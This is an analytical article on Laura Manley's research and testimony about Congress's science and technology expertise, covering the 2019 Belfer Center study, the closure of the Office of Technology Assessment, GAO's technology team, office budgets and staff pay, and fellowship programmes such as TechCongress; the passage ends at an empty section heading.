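# Laura Manley on Technical Expertise in Congress and Government

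## Why Manley says Congress cannot use the technical advice it gets

Laura Manley is a technology policy researcher at Harvard Kennedy School who has studied how the US Congress learns about science and technology. She is executive director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics and Public Policy. She was previously the founding director of the Technology and Public Purpose Project (TAPP), a programme at the school's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs that aimed to reduce the social harms of new technologies. Ash Carter, a former Secretary of Defense, led TAPP as faculty director. Before TAPP, Manley co-founded the Center for Open Data Enterprise, a Washington group that works with governments on using their data, according to the Shorenstein Center's staff profile *Laura Manley*.

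Manley argues that Congress receives a great deal of technical advice but lacks the staff, money and institutions to use it. She, Mike Miesen and three colleagues made this case in September 2019 in the Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*, subtitled *Improving Congress's Science and Technology Expertise*. That December she presented it to the House science committee, with a written statement, the *Testimony of Laura Manley Before the United States House Committee on Science*. In March 2020 she asked House appropriators for money to act on it, in *Laura Manley on Congressional Science and Technology Expertise*. Miesen and Manley used the main title *Building a 21st Century Congress* for two later publications. The first, a Belfer Center report of November 2020, is about careers in Congress for scientists and engineers. The second, from 2021, is about technology assessment, meaning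 studies for lawmakers of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy options.

Members of Congress take advice from inside and outside the legislature. Each member's personal office staff cover many subjects, while committee staff work on their committee's subjects and draft much of the legislation. Congress also maintains nonpartisan support agencies. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' questions and compiles background research, usually quickly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has also produced technology assessments since 2002, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote long technical studies until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Outside advice comes from executive agencies, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, universities,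 think tanks, campaign groups and lobbyists. Offices also host fellows, who are outside experts on temporary placements that Congress usually doesn't fund, and detailees, who are on loan from an agency, laboratory or university.

### The 2019 study

The Belfer Center team wanted to explain why Congress, one of the most advised bodies in the world, could look so unprepared when it dealt with new technology. Through interviews, a survey and focus groups over 18 months, they consulted more than 140 people, including members of Congress, current and former staff, scientists, lobbyists, activists and policy researchers. The team asked why offices need technical information, where they look for it and what they do with it, while the debate at the time was mostly about whether to revive OTA or enlarge GAO. Manley described this approach at the December 2019 hearing, published as the House Committee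 on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2020). She told Representative Jerry McNerney that the team had started without a hypothesis about what it would find.

In the same exchange, however, Manley agreed that the aim was to learn what was "driving the gap", so the team assumed from the start that a gap existed.

Interviews and focus groups can show how an office handles a technical question on an ordinary day, which budgets and voting records do not, but they are a poor way to measure how often anything happens. The team attributed most of its findings to "several" or "multiple" staffers, nearly all anonymous, so a reader often cannot tell whether three people or thirty made a complaint. The team also did not compare offices that had technical staff with similar offices that had none, so the study cannot establish that such staff change what a bill contains or how a member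 votes.

The interviewees included people who supply advice to Congress and people who run programmes that place experts there. Both groups have reasons to think that Congress needs more expertise. According to the Belfer Center's 2020 report, not one interviewee in either study thought Congress had enough. That agreement is some evidence of a shortage, but it would be stronger evidence if the sample had included known sceptics of spending on Congress.

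### From too much advice to too little capacity

Members of Congress face technical questions whether or not they sit on a science committee. The Belfer Center team traced these questions to new inventions, disasters, national security, economic competition, the press, lobbyists and constituents. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for instance, a House select committee had five months to learn about levee engineering, telecommunications and weather prediction. One former staffer estimated that more than 80 per cent of the work was reactive.

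The evidence that demand is rising is weaker. CRS made science and technology one of its main reporting categories in 2017 and issued 90 products in it in 2018, more than the average for a category, but one year's count cannot establish a trend. The growth of technology lobbying also suggests that demand is rising. Amazon had 12 lobbyists in Washington in 2009 and 103 in 2018.

Supply is plentiful, and most of it arrives uninvited. A former staffer estimated that about 90 per cent of what an office receives is unsolicited. The staffers whom the team consulted had a different complaint about almost every supplier:

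- Lobbyists often know the newest products best, because so little about them is public, but they speak for clients.
- Academics have more credibility, and often leave out what a lawmaker could do with their findings.
- The National Academies write authoritative reports that can take years, and they do roughly five times as much work for executive agencies as for Congress.
- Agency officials have deep expertise, but congressional staff are less willing to consult them when the other party holds the executive branch, since a question can give away a legislative plan.
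- CRS is quick, and its reports on technical subjects tend to stay near the surface.

Timing is another problem. The Belfer Center team illustrated it with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused data from Facebook. When such a story breaks, reporters call and a personal office has to understand it quickly. The office might have a staffer read up on it or ask committee staff a few questions. A CRS report on earlier privacy and social media bills would take a bit longer and could inform the member's own bill. A full expert study of social media regulation, with policy options, could take months, which is too late for the press release but in time for later hearings and legislation. No single adviser is good at all of this. One former staffer warned that offices short of time may rely too heavily on organisations with polished outreach and the capacity to keep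 in touch.

Someone in the office then has to decide whom to believe, and Manley's case depends most on this step. In her December 2019 testimony, she argued that many offices without basic technical knowledge struggle to choose which expert to consult and to weigh conflicting advice. At the hearing, she said that experts within Harvard contradict one another on whether to break up the largest technology companies.

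Staffers disagreed about how serious the difficulty is. Some told the Belfer Center team that discounting for bias is part of the job, and that a partial source is fine if the reader knows its position. A former staffer who now supplies technical information thought many staffers cannot correct for bias on issues that do not divide neatly by party, such as intellectual property, biotechnology or social media regulation. That is plausible, because a staffer can judge a source by its allies on a familiar partisan issue but has to know something about the subject when the alliances are unclear.

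The team said congressional offices lack absorptive capacity, the ability to find, judge and use the information they receive. They referred readers to Grant Tudor and Justin Warner for the concept, whose own Belfer Center report proposed a new technology office for Congress. If absorptive capacity is the main problem, more advice alone will not do much. Manley told Representative Don Beyer at the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology hearing that even if Congress brought back OTA and kept building up GAO, offices without better staff might still be unable to take in the results.

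Manley still thought Congress should improve its supply of technical advice. She called the choice between a stronger support agency and stronger congressional offices a false one, because requests range from a quick factual check to a study of a whole technology, and neither an agency nor a larger staff could handle all of them.

### The staffing record

The strongest evidence that Congress struggles to absorb technical advice is its loss of staff. Committee staff fell 38 per cent, from 3,575 in 1979 to about 2,213 in 2015, according to the Belfer Center team. Over the same years, staff at the support agencies fell 41 per cent, from 6,499 to 3,833. Much of the committee decline came in the mid-1990s, when the majority party chose to cut congressional spending.

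Personal offices meanwhile moved staff out of Washington to deal with constituents. District offices held 34.6 per cent of House personal staff in 1979 and 47.3 per cent in 2016. Furnas and LaPira report in *Congressional Brain Drain* that the share of staff in Washington offices fell from more than 70 per cent in the 1970s to 50 per cent in recent years. More than half of House staff were under 30 in 2019, and a 2017 report on Congress found that no position in a personal office or committee had a median tenure above four years. Manley testified in March 2020 that overworked staff have no time to develop expertise in the technical subjects they cover.

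These numbers are better evidence that Congress shrank than that it became less technical, because they cover all staff and don't show how many of the lost posts belonged to scientists or engineers. The starting year also makes the fall look steep, because Congress spent the 1970s building up its own expertise. Members were already unhappy before that build-up. Tudor and Warner's *Congress flying blind* quotes Charles Mosher, a Republican representative, complaining in 1972 that executive agencies had Congress "outmanned and outgunned". Detailees have since made up part of the loss, and by one study's count their number on committees has quadrupled. The series ends in 2015, before GAO set up its dedicated technology team in January 2019.

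The Belfer Center team's only figure for technical staff came from an agency leader, who estimated that about 5 per cent of members, or some 27 of the 535, have someone with a scientific or technical background in their personal office. The team acknowledged in a note that data on staffers' education are hard to collect, but called the estimate "directionally correct" after checking it with current and former staffers. It is therefore only an informed guess that those staffers found believable.

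Among senior congressional staff surveyed in 2016, only 15 per cent were very satisfied with the knowledge, skills and abilities of staff in their chamber. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) reports that 81 per cent of senior staffers surveyed that year called access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 per cent were very satisfied with what they had. These figures fit Manley's view that Congress has problems with both its staff's abilities and the outside expertise available to them. They fit less well with the simpler claim that Congress already has all the good advice it needs.

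A second study reached much the same conclusion within weeks. Congress had directed CRS to commission a review from the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a nonprofit that advises governments on management. NAPA's staff interviewed about 127 people. Michael McCord, a member of the study's five-person panel, told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that improving Congress's ability to absorb information was just as important as increasing the supply of it. Tim Persons, GAO's chief scientist, thought it significant that the two studies had agreed on this independently.

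NAPA's work and the Belfer Center's were not wholly independent, because NAPA interviewed Manley and reviewed the Belfer team's interview plan. Others who agree come from the same small circle. Zach Graves, of the policy group Lincoln Network, wrote in *Testimony of Zach Graves to the U.S. House of Representatives* (2020) that NAPA had reaffirmed a narrative of decline in the legislative branch. Graves had also reviewed a draft of the Belfer report. Harvard's Ash Center, announcing a paper by Graves and Daniel Schuman, blamed the same loss of agency expertise and committee staff. The agreement shows that specialists in congressional reform share a diagnosis, but it is weaker as independent confirmation.

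McCord told the committee that no organisation can create more time in a member's day, a limit that staffing figures don't show. The Belfer Center team had noted a leaked 2013 presentation that advised new members to spend at least four hours of each working day in Washington raising campaign money. A well-staffed office can reduce how much a member has to read, but the member still has to make the political decision about what deserves attention.

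### Ignorance or incentives

Early in their report, the Belfer Center team considered whether Congress knows enough but has other reasons not to act, and said that such explanations "ring a bit hollow". Their appendix is harder to reconcile with that dismissal. There they named two root causes of Congress's weakness in science and technology, a lack of money and structural impediments, chiefly polarisation and the electoral reward for denying the other party a win.

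They also reported that party leaders increasingly bypass committees. In the Congress of 2013–14, more than half of the major bills that reached the Senate floor, and about 40 per cent of those that reached the House floor, had skipped committee. This complicates both the diagnosis and the remedy, because a committee's technical staff have little chance to improve a bill that never comes before it.

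Manley's leading example shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. At the hearing, Eddie Bernice Johnson, chairwoman of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, asked each witness to name an issue that Congress had failed to address because it lacked technical capacity, and Manley named data privacy. She wrote in her testimony that the European Union had set the standard with its General Data Protection Regulation, that California had passed its own law, and that Congress had left the rest to a patchwork of state and local rules.

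But by then Congress had detailed European and Californian laws to borrow from. A federal privacy law has to settle some technical questions, such as when data are truly anonymous. Other choices, such as whether to override California's law or let individuals sue, are largely about who gains and who loses. Experts can explain the consequences of each choice, but they cannot supply a majority for one. Manley showed that Congress had not legislated, but she only inferred that lack of knowledge was the reason.

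Representative Conor Lamb, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said at the hearing that members respond to their constituents and do not sit thinking up ideas "like philosopher kings". He asked for a problem in an ordinary constituent's life that better technical advice might solve. Manley offered the dispute over breaking up technology companies. Lamb called it a good example of experts disagreeing, and doubted that the public ranked it near the top of the problems facing a working-class person. In his view, Congress lacks public pressure, and more scientists on the staff would not produce it.

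Lamb warmed to the idea when Persons talked about rural access to 5G and about software that sorts job applicants, which has to be checked for compliance with civil rights law. Lamb said that such advice was almost like having interpreters. The exchange suggests that Manley's argument is strongest on problems that members already want to solve but do not understand well enough to write rules for.

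Miesen and Manley later conceded much of the objection. In the Belfer Center's 2020 report, they wrote that more scientists and engineers would not end polarisation or fully offset lobbying. Such staff would not persuade members that humans are changing the climate if those members' political incentives required them to pretend otherwise, or get members to defy powerful figures in their own party. In 2021 they added that keeping OTA might have changed nothing, because the forces that led Congress to close it would still have existed.

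Ash Carter was more hopeful. In an opinion article in *The Hill*, he answered the worry about polarisation by pointing out that the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress had unanimously recommended a restructured OTA. This is a fair reply to the claim that the parties cannot agree on anything in this area, but the committee could not introduce legislation, and its recommendation did not oblige anyone to fund the office or heed its advice.

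Two episodes from OTA's history show that good advice can influence Congress, but only to a point. President Jimmy Carter's administration proposed spending $86 billion on synthetic fuel made from coal. In 1982 OTA judged such fuels a less certain way to reduce oil imports than other options, and Congress cut more than $60 billion from the plan. The Belfer Center team credited the OTA study with the cut but did not examine Congress's other reasons for making it.

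At the 2019 House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology hearing, two members disagreed about OTA's work on Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. Bill Foster, a Democrat and a physicist, said that Congress would have saved tens of billions of dollars had it paid attention to that work. Bill Posey, a Republican, cited an OTA paper on the programme as a possible breach of national security while arguing that the office had become partisan. Scientists on Posey's staff could have explained the physics to him, but he might still not have trusted the office that published the paper. Foster complained that people hear a correct scientific point about missile defence as a partisan one.

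## Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment or building up the GAO

OTA, which Posey distrusted and Foster wanted to bring back, had rules meant to prevent this kind of quarrel. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on its governing board and approved its studies. Peter Blair, who worked at OTA from 1983 to 1996 and later joined the National Academies, told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that requests came from the leaders of both parties on a committee, most often in both chambers. A member would therefore have needed the other party's support to get a study meant to embarrass that party.

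OTA's staff built a team for each study, recruited outside experts and interested parties to advise it, and sent the work to external reviewers. Miesen and Manley write that the office had about 200 staff at its height, two-thirds of them researchers. More than half of the researchers had doctorates. By one estimate, 40 per cent of the staff were professionals on temporary assignments, so the office could change its expertise as its subjects changed.

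OTA's researchers set out where scientists agreed, where they disagreed and what nobody yet knew, then described the likely consequences of each policy option without recommending one. Blair contrasted this with the National Academies, whose committees usually give an authoritative view on what to do. He thought OTA's method worked better when a dispute was partly ideological.

After OTA finished a study, its authors remained available to committees and often to individual members, who could ask them about the subject without reading the report. Two former chairs of the board called them "shared staff". This part of OTA's work was closest to what Manley thinks Congress lacks, because it gave offices advice and also helped them use it.

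Amo Houghton, the New York Republican who chaired OTA's board when the office closed, counted nearly 750 OTA publications in *In Memoriam* (1995). His total included background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings, so there were fewer full assessments. OTA started about 20 projects and consulted several hundred outsiders a year, and in some years as many as 1,500.

### Why Congress closed it

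Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, for the first time in 40 years, and wanted to shrink the government, starting with Congress. OTA was an easy target. Miesen and Manley cite the political scientist Bruce Bimber, who argued that closing it let legislators advertise that they had eliminated an entire congressional agency. Most members would also lose little, because OTA mainly served committee chairs and their staff, according to Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Dumb on Tech and How It Can Get Smart* (2019).

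Some Republicans opposed closing the Office of Technology Assessment, and 48 voted for one attempt to save it. The office's final report lists Republican senators Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens among the members who offered amendments to keep it funded.

Many conservatives had nevertheless distrusted OTA since its 1984 paper on missile defence in space, the one Posey complained about. Ash Carter, who later led TAPP, wrote the paper, and Washington Monthly quotes his conclusion that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to guide national policy. Carter's role gives OTA's critics a reason not to see Harvard's project as neutral, though it does not discredit Manley's research, which rests on interviews with many other people.

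At the 2019 hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Frank Lucas, its senior Republican, recalled that many in his party had thought OTA duplicated other agencies and had drifted from its unbiased purpose. Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, said that OTA's reports often took too long and that committee chairs had withheld some from other members. A new law could fix the delays and the withholding, but it could do much less about the suspicion of bias, because the old office already had an evenly divided board and outside review.

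### The synthetic fuels study

Supporters of OTA often argue that it saved far more than it cost. Miesen and Manley credited OTA's 1982 synthetic fuels study with a $60 billion cut, citing a Washington Monthly article. The article made a weaker claim, that OTA's findings had persuaded Congress "in part", and attributed the figure to Blair, a former OTA official.

Both accounts also make the money sound more like a budget than it was. *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy* (Rothberg, 1983), written for CRS while the programme was still running, explains that a 1980 law created a federal corporation to support private fuel plants, mainly through price and loan guarantees. The corporation could receive up to $88 billion over 12 years, but the law authorised only $20 billion at first. Before it could receive the other $68 billion, Congress had to approve the corporation's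 strategy, due in 1984, pass further resolutions and then appropriate the money. By mid-1982 the corporation had about $14.9 billion.

Congress had therefore probably never appropriated most of the $60 billion. It did choose not to begin the second phase, but it did not take back $60 billion that the corporation was about to spend.

OTA's study was relevant to that choice and came early enough to affect it. In the summary, OTA told Congress that it would have to decide whether to continue into the second phase, and compared synthetic fuels with more efficient cars as ways to import less oil.

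But the programme was already failing for other reasons. Rothberg reported that by February 1983 the Reagan administration had said it would not ask for more money. More than 90 groups had sought support, and the corporation had rejected most of their proposals as too weak. The law's goal was 500,000 barrels a day, but Rothberg thought that even 30,000 to 60,000 by 1987 would be a major achievement.

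Oil prices then fell, weakening the commercial case for making fuel from coal. The Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* describes how companies had feared from the start that oil-exporting countries would flood the market with cheap crude once the plants were under way. In June 1985, a House subcommittee voted to abolish the corporation, which could return as much as $6.2 billion to the Treasury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Votes to Abolish Synfuels Corp* (1985). That is about a tenth of the saving credited to OTA. President Reagan signed the bill closing the corporation that December, according to Resources' *The Death of Synfuels*.

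OTA's study probably gave opponents of the programme a good argument at a useful time. Even without it, Congress was unlikely to spend the $60 billion, given a hostile president, weak projects and cheaper oil. Comparing that sum with OTA's small budget therefore greatly exaggerates the return on the office.

A smaller case may be better evidence of OTA's value. Washington Monthly reports that Congress barred most private employers from using polygraph tests after an OTA study questioned their accuracy. The accuracy of a lie detector is a technical question that bears directly on whether employers should be allowed to rely on one. Even here, the order of events does not prove that the study caused the law.

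### What a new agency would need

Miesen and Manley did not propose restoring the old office unchanged. In their 2019 report they set four requirements for a new support agency:

- It should sit inside Congress, with leaders from both parties and both chambers, so that members and staff treat its experts as trusted colleagues.
- It should consult people affected by a technology, including consumers and vulnerable groups, as well as scientists, and have outsiders review its reports.
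- It should answer urgent questions from a single office as well as produce long studies for committees.
- It should offer policy options, without choosing one or leaving them out.

OTA already met most of this specification. The third requirement would bring the largest change, because OTA was built around long studies for committees. Serving every member would also give a new agency more defenders than OTA had in 1995. The fourth requirement made some congressional staff nervous, because readers would inevitably see some options as partisan. Miesen and Manley accepted that risk because the same staff said the most useful technical advice they received came with options.

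The third requirement also has a drawback that they did not fully examine. An agency that answers quick questions from 535 members has less time for long studies, unless it has many more staff. CRS already answers quick questions, so a new agency could duplicate its work.

### How Manley came to prefer a new OTA

The 2019 report called for a new agency, although it noted that some staff considered one redundant. In December of that year, Manley was more flexible, writing that Congress had to restore OTA's function "whether that's through GAO, a new version of OTA, or another entity". She treated either OTA or GAO as a near-term measure. Separately, she called the choice between support agencies and better-staffed offices a "false choice".

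Her answers to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology were more favorable to OTA. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat who had promised in his campaign to restore the office, asked whether she had any nonpolitical reason not to re-create it. She replied, "No." She did not say she preferred this option, though, and she had already told Beyer that she thought both options were good.

She went further with Michael Waltz, a Florida Republican. Speaking only for herself, she said that large bureaucracies, and especially their cultures, are very hard to change from within. The most successful technology start-ups she had worked with understood their users from the beginning and designed for them from the ground up. She concluded that reviving OTA was not "a completely absurd idea", but should happen alongside GAO's work.

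In March 2020, Manley told House appropriators that a reconstituted OTA offered the best opportunity to give members objective and responsive expertise. She said that GAO's technology team could fill part of the gap, but that several people had doubted that an institution with an auditing culture could provide forward-looking advice on demand.

She moved from accepting either body to preferring OTA within three months, and cited no new research. The September 2019 report had already included the doubts about GAO's culture. Her audience may partly explain the difference, since the appropriators she addressed in March had drafted a bill with $6 million for OTA. She was also asking them for a specific decision, while the science committee had wanted a broader discussion. Her preference rests on a judgement about how institutions change and on the doubts of some interviewees, because GAO's dedicated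 team was only about a year old and had little record to examine.

### Whether GAO could do the job

The objection to GAO's culture has two parts. Michael McCord, who spoke for the NAPA panel at the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee hearing, said that auditors examine what an agency has already done, while technology assessment is forward-looking. People may also be less open with GAO's experts if they expect its auditors to criticise them later. McCord called this a perception and acknowledged that it might be unfair. NAPA proposed separating the technology team from GAO's audit work as far as possible.

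Tim Persons, who led GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) team, replied that GAO had changed before. It began with financial audits and moved into evaluating government programmes in the 1970s. He also argued that GAO's auditing standards already resembled the scientific method, since they require sound data, balanced sources and an independent check.

GAO had already made some progress toward meeting the four requirements in the 2019 report. It is part of Congress, and by December 2019 Persons's team was producing one-page explainers within weeks, descriptive studies in six to nine months and full assessments in 12 to 18 months. The team had begun to include policy options that year. It had just over 70 staff, more than 90 per cent of them with advanced degrees, and planned to reach 140. Persons said it could do a good deal of the work Congress needed, but GAO took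 no official position on whether it could do everything.

Blair told the committee that GAO had involved outside experts only modestly and still relied mainly on internal review. He also said that no GAO assessment so far had answered a bipartisan request from committees in both chambers. Persons objected to any suggestion that committees were ignoring the work, because nearly a dozen had asked for it. The two statements are compatible, since those requests lacked the bipartisan backing that had protected OTA's studies.

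GAO's output was also small. Some staff told Miesen and Manley that the team could complete only two or three substantial technology projects a year, compared with the 20 or so that OTA used to start. They were estimating as users of the team's work, before it had finished hiring.

Bill Foster had a different complaint, that GAO has to rank requests and members without seniority often lose out. The criticism is fair, but the old OTA also worked mainly for senior members. A new office would need different rules and enough staff to carry them out.

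### Duplication, durability and a division of labour

Bill Posey told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that his constituents would need a very good argument to support a new agency that repeated the work of one that had failed. Lucas preferred to see what Congress could get from GAO, whose technology work appropriators had already expanded. He warned against looking at OTA through "rose-colored glasses".

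Blair's evidence weighs against the claim that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. After OTA closed, congressional requests to the National Academies doubled, but they returned to their earlier trend the next year. CRS never tried to fill the gap, and GAO had filled it only modestly after 17 years. If other agencies had already been doing OTA's job, they should have been able to absorb it more easily. A sceptic could answer that the brief rise in requests shows that Congress did not miss the studies very much.

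McCord offered a compromise. NAPA recommended that CRS expand its quick services and that GAO expand its assessments. Congress would also create a small office under a science and technology adviser, who would help committees recruit experts, report each year on coming developments and lead a council to prevent duplication. After two years, Congress would review the results and could still move towards a full OTA.

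His main reason was that a modest office was more likely to win and keep support, since Congress had declined to revive OTA for almost 25 years. Casten pressed him for a reason that did not depend on politics, and McCord did not really give one. He also acknowledged that NAPA had not set out to judge whether OTA had succeeded and had not compared the two bodies' costs and benefits. NAPA's report is therefore a case for what Congress might accept, and contains little about which body would give better advice.

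Blair thought Congress should use each body for what it does best. He considered an independent office on OTA's model the best way to assess technology, but thought GAO, by combining its audits with its new technical skills, could evaluate how agencies run their programmes better than an OTA study alone. This fits Manley's finding that offices need different kinds of help at different times. Blair's preference for OTA's model is unsurprising, since he had spent 13 years there and written a book about it, but he still saw a substantial role for GAO.

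### What each option would cost

The figures below come from different years and cover different things. Persons, McCord and Blair gave theirs at the 2019 hearing.

| Option | Yearly cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| GAO's technology team in 2019 | About $15 million | 70 staff |
| The same team at its planned size | About $30 million | 140 staff, without payments to outside experts |
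| OTA in its last full year | $22–25 million | The whole office, in 1995 money |
| NAPA's proposed advisory office | $5–10 million | A small coordinating staff |
| The House's 2019 proposal for OTA | $6 million | A first step towards reopening |
| A modern equivalent of OTA | Nearer $100 million | Zach Graves's 2026 estimate |

Blair gave OTA's final budget as $25 million, while other accounts put it at about $22 million. Representative Jerry McNerney calculated at the hearing that the higher figure equaled about $37 million in 2019 dollars. GAO's planned team would have cost a little less, not counting outside experts. Persons believed that OTA had about 140 full-time posts when it closed, so the two bodies would have cost roughly the same for the same number of people, and cost gives little reason to choose one over the other.

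The $6 million proposal Congress considered in 2019 would have funded a much smaller office than its supporters had in mind. At GAO's rate of about $214,000 per post, it would have paid for fewer than 30 people. Graves's estimate is roughly twice OTA's old budget, adjusted for inflation. If he is right, a serious revival would cost much more than $6 million.

### What Congress did

Manley's March 2020 testimony asked Congress to try again after two recent attempts to revive the OTA had failed. In 2018, a proposal by Mark Takano, a California Democrat, to bring back a modest OTA lost in the House by 23 votes. Washington Monthly expected it to do better once Democrats controlled the chamber. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* reports that the House included the $6 million in its 2020 spending bill the next year. The final agreement with the Senate left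 the money out.

Takano and Foster also introduced the OTA Improvement and Enhancement Act in the House, and Republican Thom Tillis and Democrat Mazie Hirono introduced it in the Senate. Foster told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that it would let any member propose a study and get briefings or technical help without waiting for the board's approval. It would also require interim findings and bring in experts from universities and industry for limited periods. The bill addressed several old complaints about speed and access, but it did not become law. OTA still legally exists but has no funding.

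Congress has instead paid for technology assessment through GAO. That looked politically safer in 2019, because GAO was large, established and useful to both parties, but it looks less secure now. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget of about $812 million by almost half. The final law for 2026 kept the budget flat, but the proposal put the technology team at risk along with the auditors. A team inside GAO can lose money in a dispute over audits unrelated to technology, though a separate OTA would be easier to abolish, as the original was in 1995.

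## Technical staff, fellowships and pay

Manley wants technical staff in members' offices because they could question visiting lobbyists, which GAO or a revived OTA can't do through a report. They could also judge the conflicting expert advice she described to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. When Chairwoman Johnson asked about Congress's reliance on executive-branch scientists, Manley replied that consulting them was fine, but that offices need independent analysis to weigh what they hear against their own priorities.

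One outside expert told Miesen and Manley that fellows are valuable because a staffer with a small technical question can ask a colleague in the same office, but may never get round to asking a support agency. Fellows often know whom to call when a question is outside their own field.

But putting one scientist in each office spreads expertise thinly. A chemist may know little about encryption, and most offices deal with both subjects only occasionally. NAPA preferred to put advisers on the committees with major oversight responsibilities, where their work would reach more legislation. That would be cheaper than staffing every office, but it would help less with bills that bypass committees.

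### From intern to staffer

Congressional offices often hire from within, giving good interns entry-level jobs and then promoting them. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said at the 2019 hearing that virtually everyone in his office except the chief had started as an intern.

This system lets offices see how people cope with the work before hiring them, but it suits applicants who are young and can afford to work for little or nothing. Someone with a doctorate has little reason to begin as an unpaid intern, and offices have few other ways to recruit experienced outsiders. The work itself can also put scientists off. Several people told Miesen and Manley that staffers have to be "a mile wide and an inch deep", while technical experts tend to be the reverse. In their 2020 report, Miesen and Manley also write that many scientists and engineers worry that employers will see policy work as a waste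 of their degree.

Manley proposed paid internships for students, with academic credit for a semester in Washington. She wanted universities, national laboratories and foundations to advertise congressional jobs to experienced scientists, and offices to create a hiring route for them that does not start with an internship.

### What a House office can pay

In 2018 the average House office had an allowance of $1,368,520 for staff and other official expenses. Offices typically spent about 75 per cent of it, or roughly $1,026,000, on staff, and could employ up to 18 permanent staff between Washington and the district. An office that filled all 18 posts could therefore pay an average salary of about $57,000.

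If such an office hired one technologist for $150,000, it would have about $876,000 left for the other 17 people, or $51,600 each, nearly a tenth less than before.

Real offices pay staff different salaries and do not have to fill every post. With 12 staff, the same budget would allow an average of about $85,500, but fewer people would have to do the same work. The $57,000 figure therefore shows the trade-off an office faces, but it is a poor guide to what staffers earned in 2018. One staffer described the result to Miesen and Manley: "You can't afford the people who know enough to know what you don't know."

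Manley proposed increasing office budgets, removing the cap on staff numbers and raising the ceiling on staff pay. The budget matters most because, without more money, an office could only divide the same sum among more people, and could pay an expert more only by paying colleagues less or leaving posts empty. In March 2020, Manley told House appropriators that the office allowance was 15 per cent lower than a decade earlier, after inflation. She also asked for larger committee budgets.

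Beyer agreed and asked how to get this passed, since members had not managed it. Manley said she had no "special formula" and that it would be slow and politically difficult. McCord, of the NAPA panel, said part of the problem was that staff could not earn more than members, who had not raised their own pay. Miesen and Manley had also assumed that raising the ceiling for staff pay would require a raise for members.

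In August 2021 Speaker Nancy Pelosi allowed House staff to earn up to $199,300, while members' salaries stayed at $174,000. Congress then increased funding for House offices by 21 per cent for 2022, and Pelosi set a minimum staff salary of $45,000. These changes met much of Manley's request on pay, but the cap of 18 permanent staff per member remained. Congress also did not reserve any of the money for technical staff, so offices could use it to hire a technologist or to keep the generalists they already had.

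Manley also wanted more money for the support agencies. There was an attempt to halve GAO's budget in 2025, but a legislative branch spending bill would now give the agency nearly 6 per cent more than in fiscal 2026, according to *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026).

### What fellows and detailees add

Fellowships let offices avoid the intern route and the pay problem. An outside organisation selects the experts, usually pays them and introduces them to Congress. The fellows then interview with offices and do much the same work as permanent staff, typically for a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run such a programme since 1973. TechCongress, a nonprofit founded by the former congressional staffer Travis Moore, placed its first two fellows in 2016.

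Detailees usually come through a one-off arrangement between an office and their employer, often under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The office typically pays nothing. Beyer said scientists from the Environmental Protection Agency had worked in his office in two different years and helped it develop good legislation.

Miesen and Manley's best example of what a fellow can add is J.C. Cannon, a former Microsoft program manager who worked for the House Ways and Means Committee in 2016 as a TechCongress fellow. Cannon was working on a proposal to give medical devices ID numbers, so that patients could be told if, say, their heart valves came from a defective batch. An industry lobbyist came to complain that this would be very hard to implement. Cannon asked which data schema and interfaces the companies used, said it sounded like a day's work and offered to talk it through. The lobbyist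 became flustered and soon left.

The story is Cannon's account, and it leaves out the lobbyist's side and what happened to the proposal. It still shows why technical knowledge is useful inside an office, because Cannon could challenge the claim during the meeting instead of asking an expert later, as a generalist might have. David Shorr, who evaluated TechCongress independently, found that both fellows and their supervisors valued this kind of checking. A former member of Congress said that fellows can also help an office tell whether a dispute is about science or politics.

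Fellows also let members get technical help from someone whose politics they do not share. One committee staffer told Miesen and Manley that taking advice on one issue from a fellow is very different from hiring a political opponent. Other staffers thought this was a bigger concern for Republicans. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation still sees a shortage of technical talent "especially on the right".

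Offices want more fellows than they can get. Moore said the average TechCongress fellow received offers from eight offices. Manley told appropriators in March 2020 that congressional offices and committees had wanted 100 AAAS fellows in the latest cycle, but there was money for only 33. Fellows are free to the offices, so these figures do not show how many offices would hire an expert from their own budget.

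### Short stays and lost experience

A one-year fellowship leaves little time to learn how Congress works and then do something useful. The 2026 TechCongress fellows began with three weeks of orientation in January and interviewed with offices in February and March (TechCongress, 2026), so as much as a quarter of the year can pass before a fellow starts work in an office. Busy staff then have to teach the fellow how that office operates.

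Some staffers also complained that technical experts are too specialised to switch subjects, or prefer to stay in their own field. Temporary details also take scientists away from the agencies that lend them.

The biggest loss comes when a fellowship ends, because the fellow leaves with what they have learned about Congress and the office has to start again with someone new. Former fellows may remain useful contacts, but they are no longer in the office to question lobbyists. TechCongress hopes that offices will see the value of fellows and create permanent technology jobs, eventually making the programme unnecessary.

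TechCongress has placed more than 130 fellows, and 35 of them, roughly a quarter, have become full-time congressional staffers. That is a good result for a temporary programme. Five of the 35 were from the 2025 class, including one who became a technical policy adviser to the Senate homeland security committee. But some of the 35 may have filled existing jobs, so the figure does not show how many offices created a new technical post.

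### Who pays for the experts

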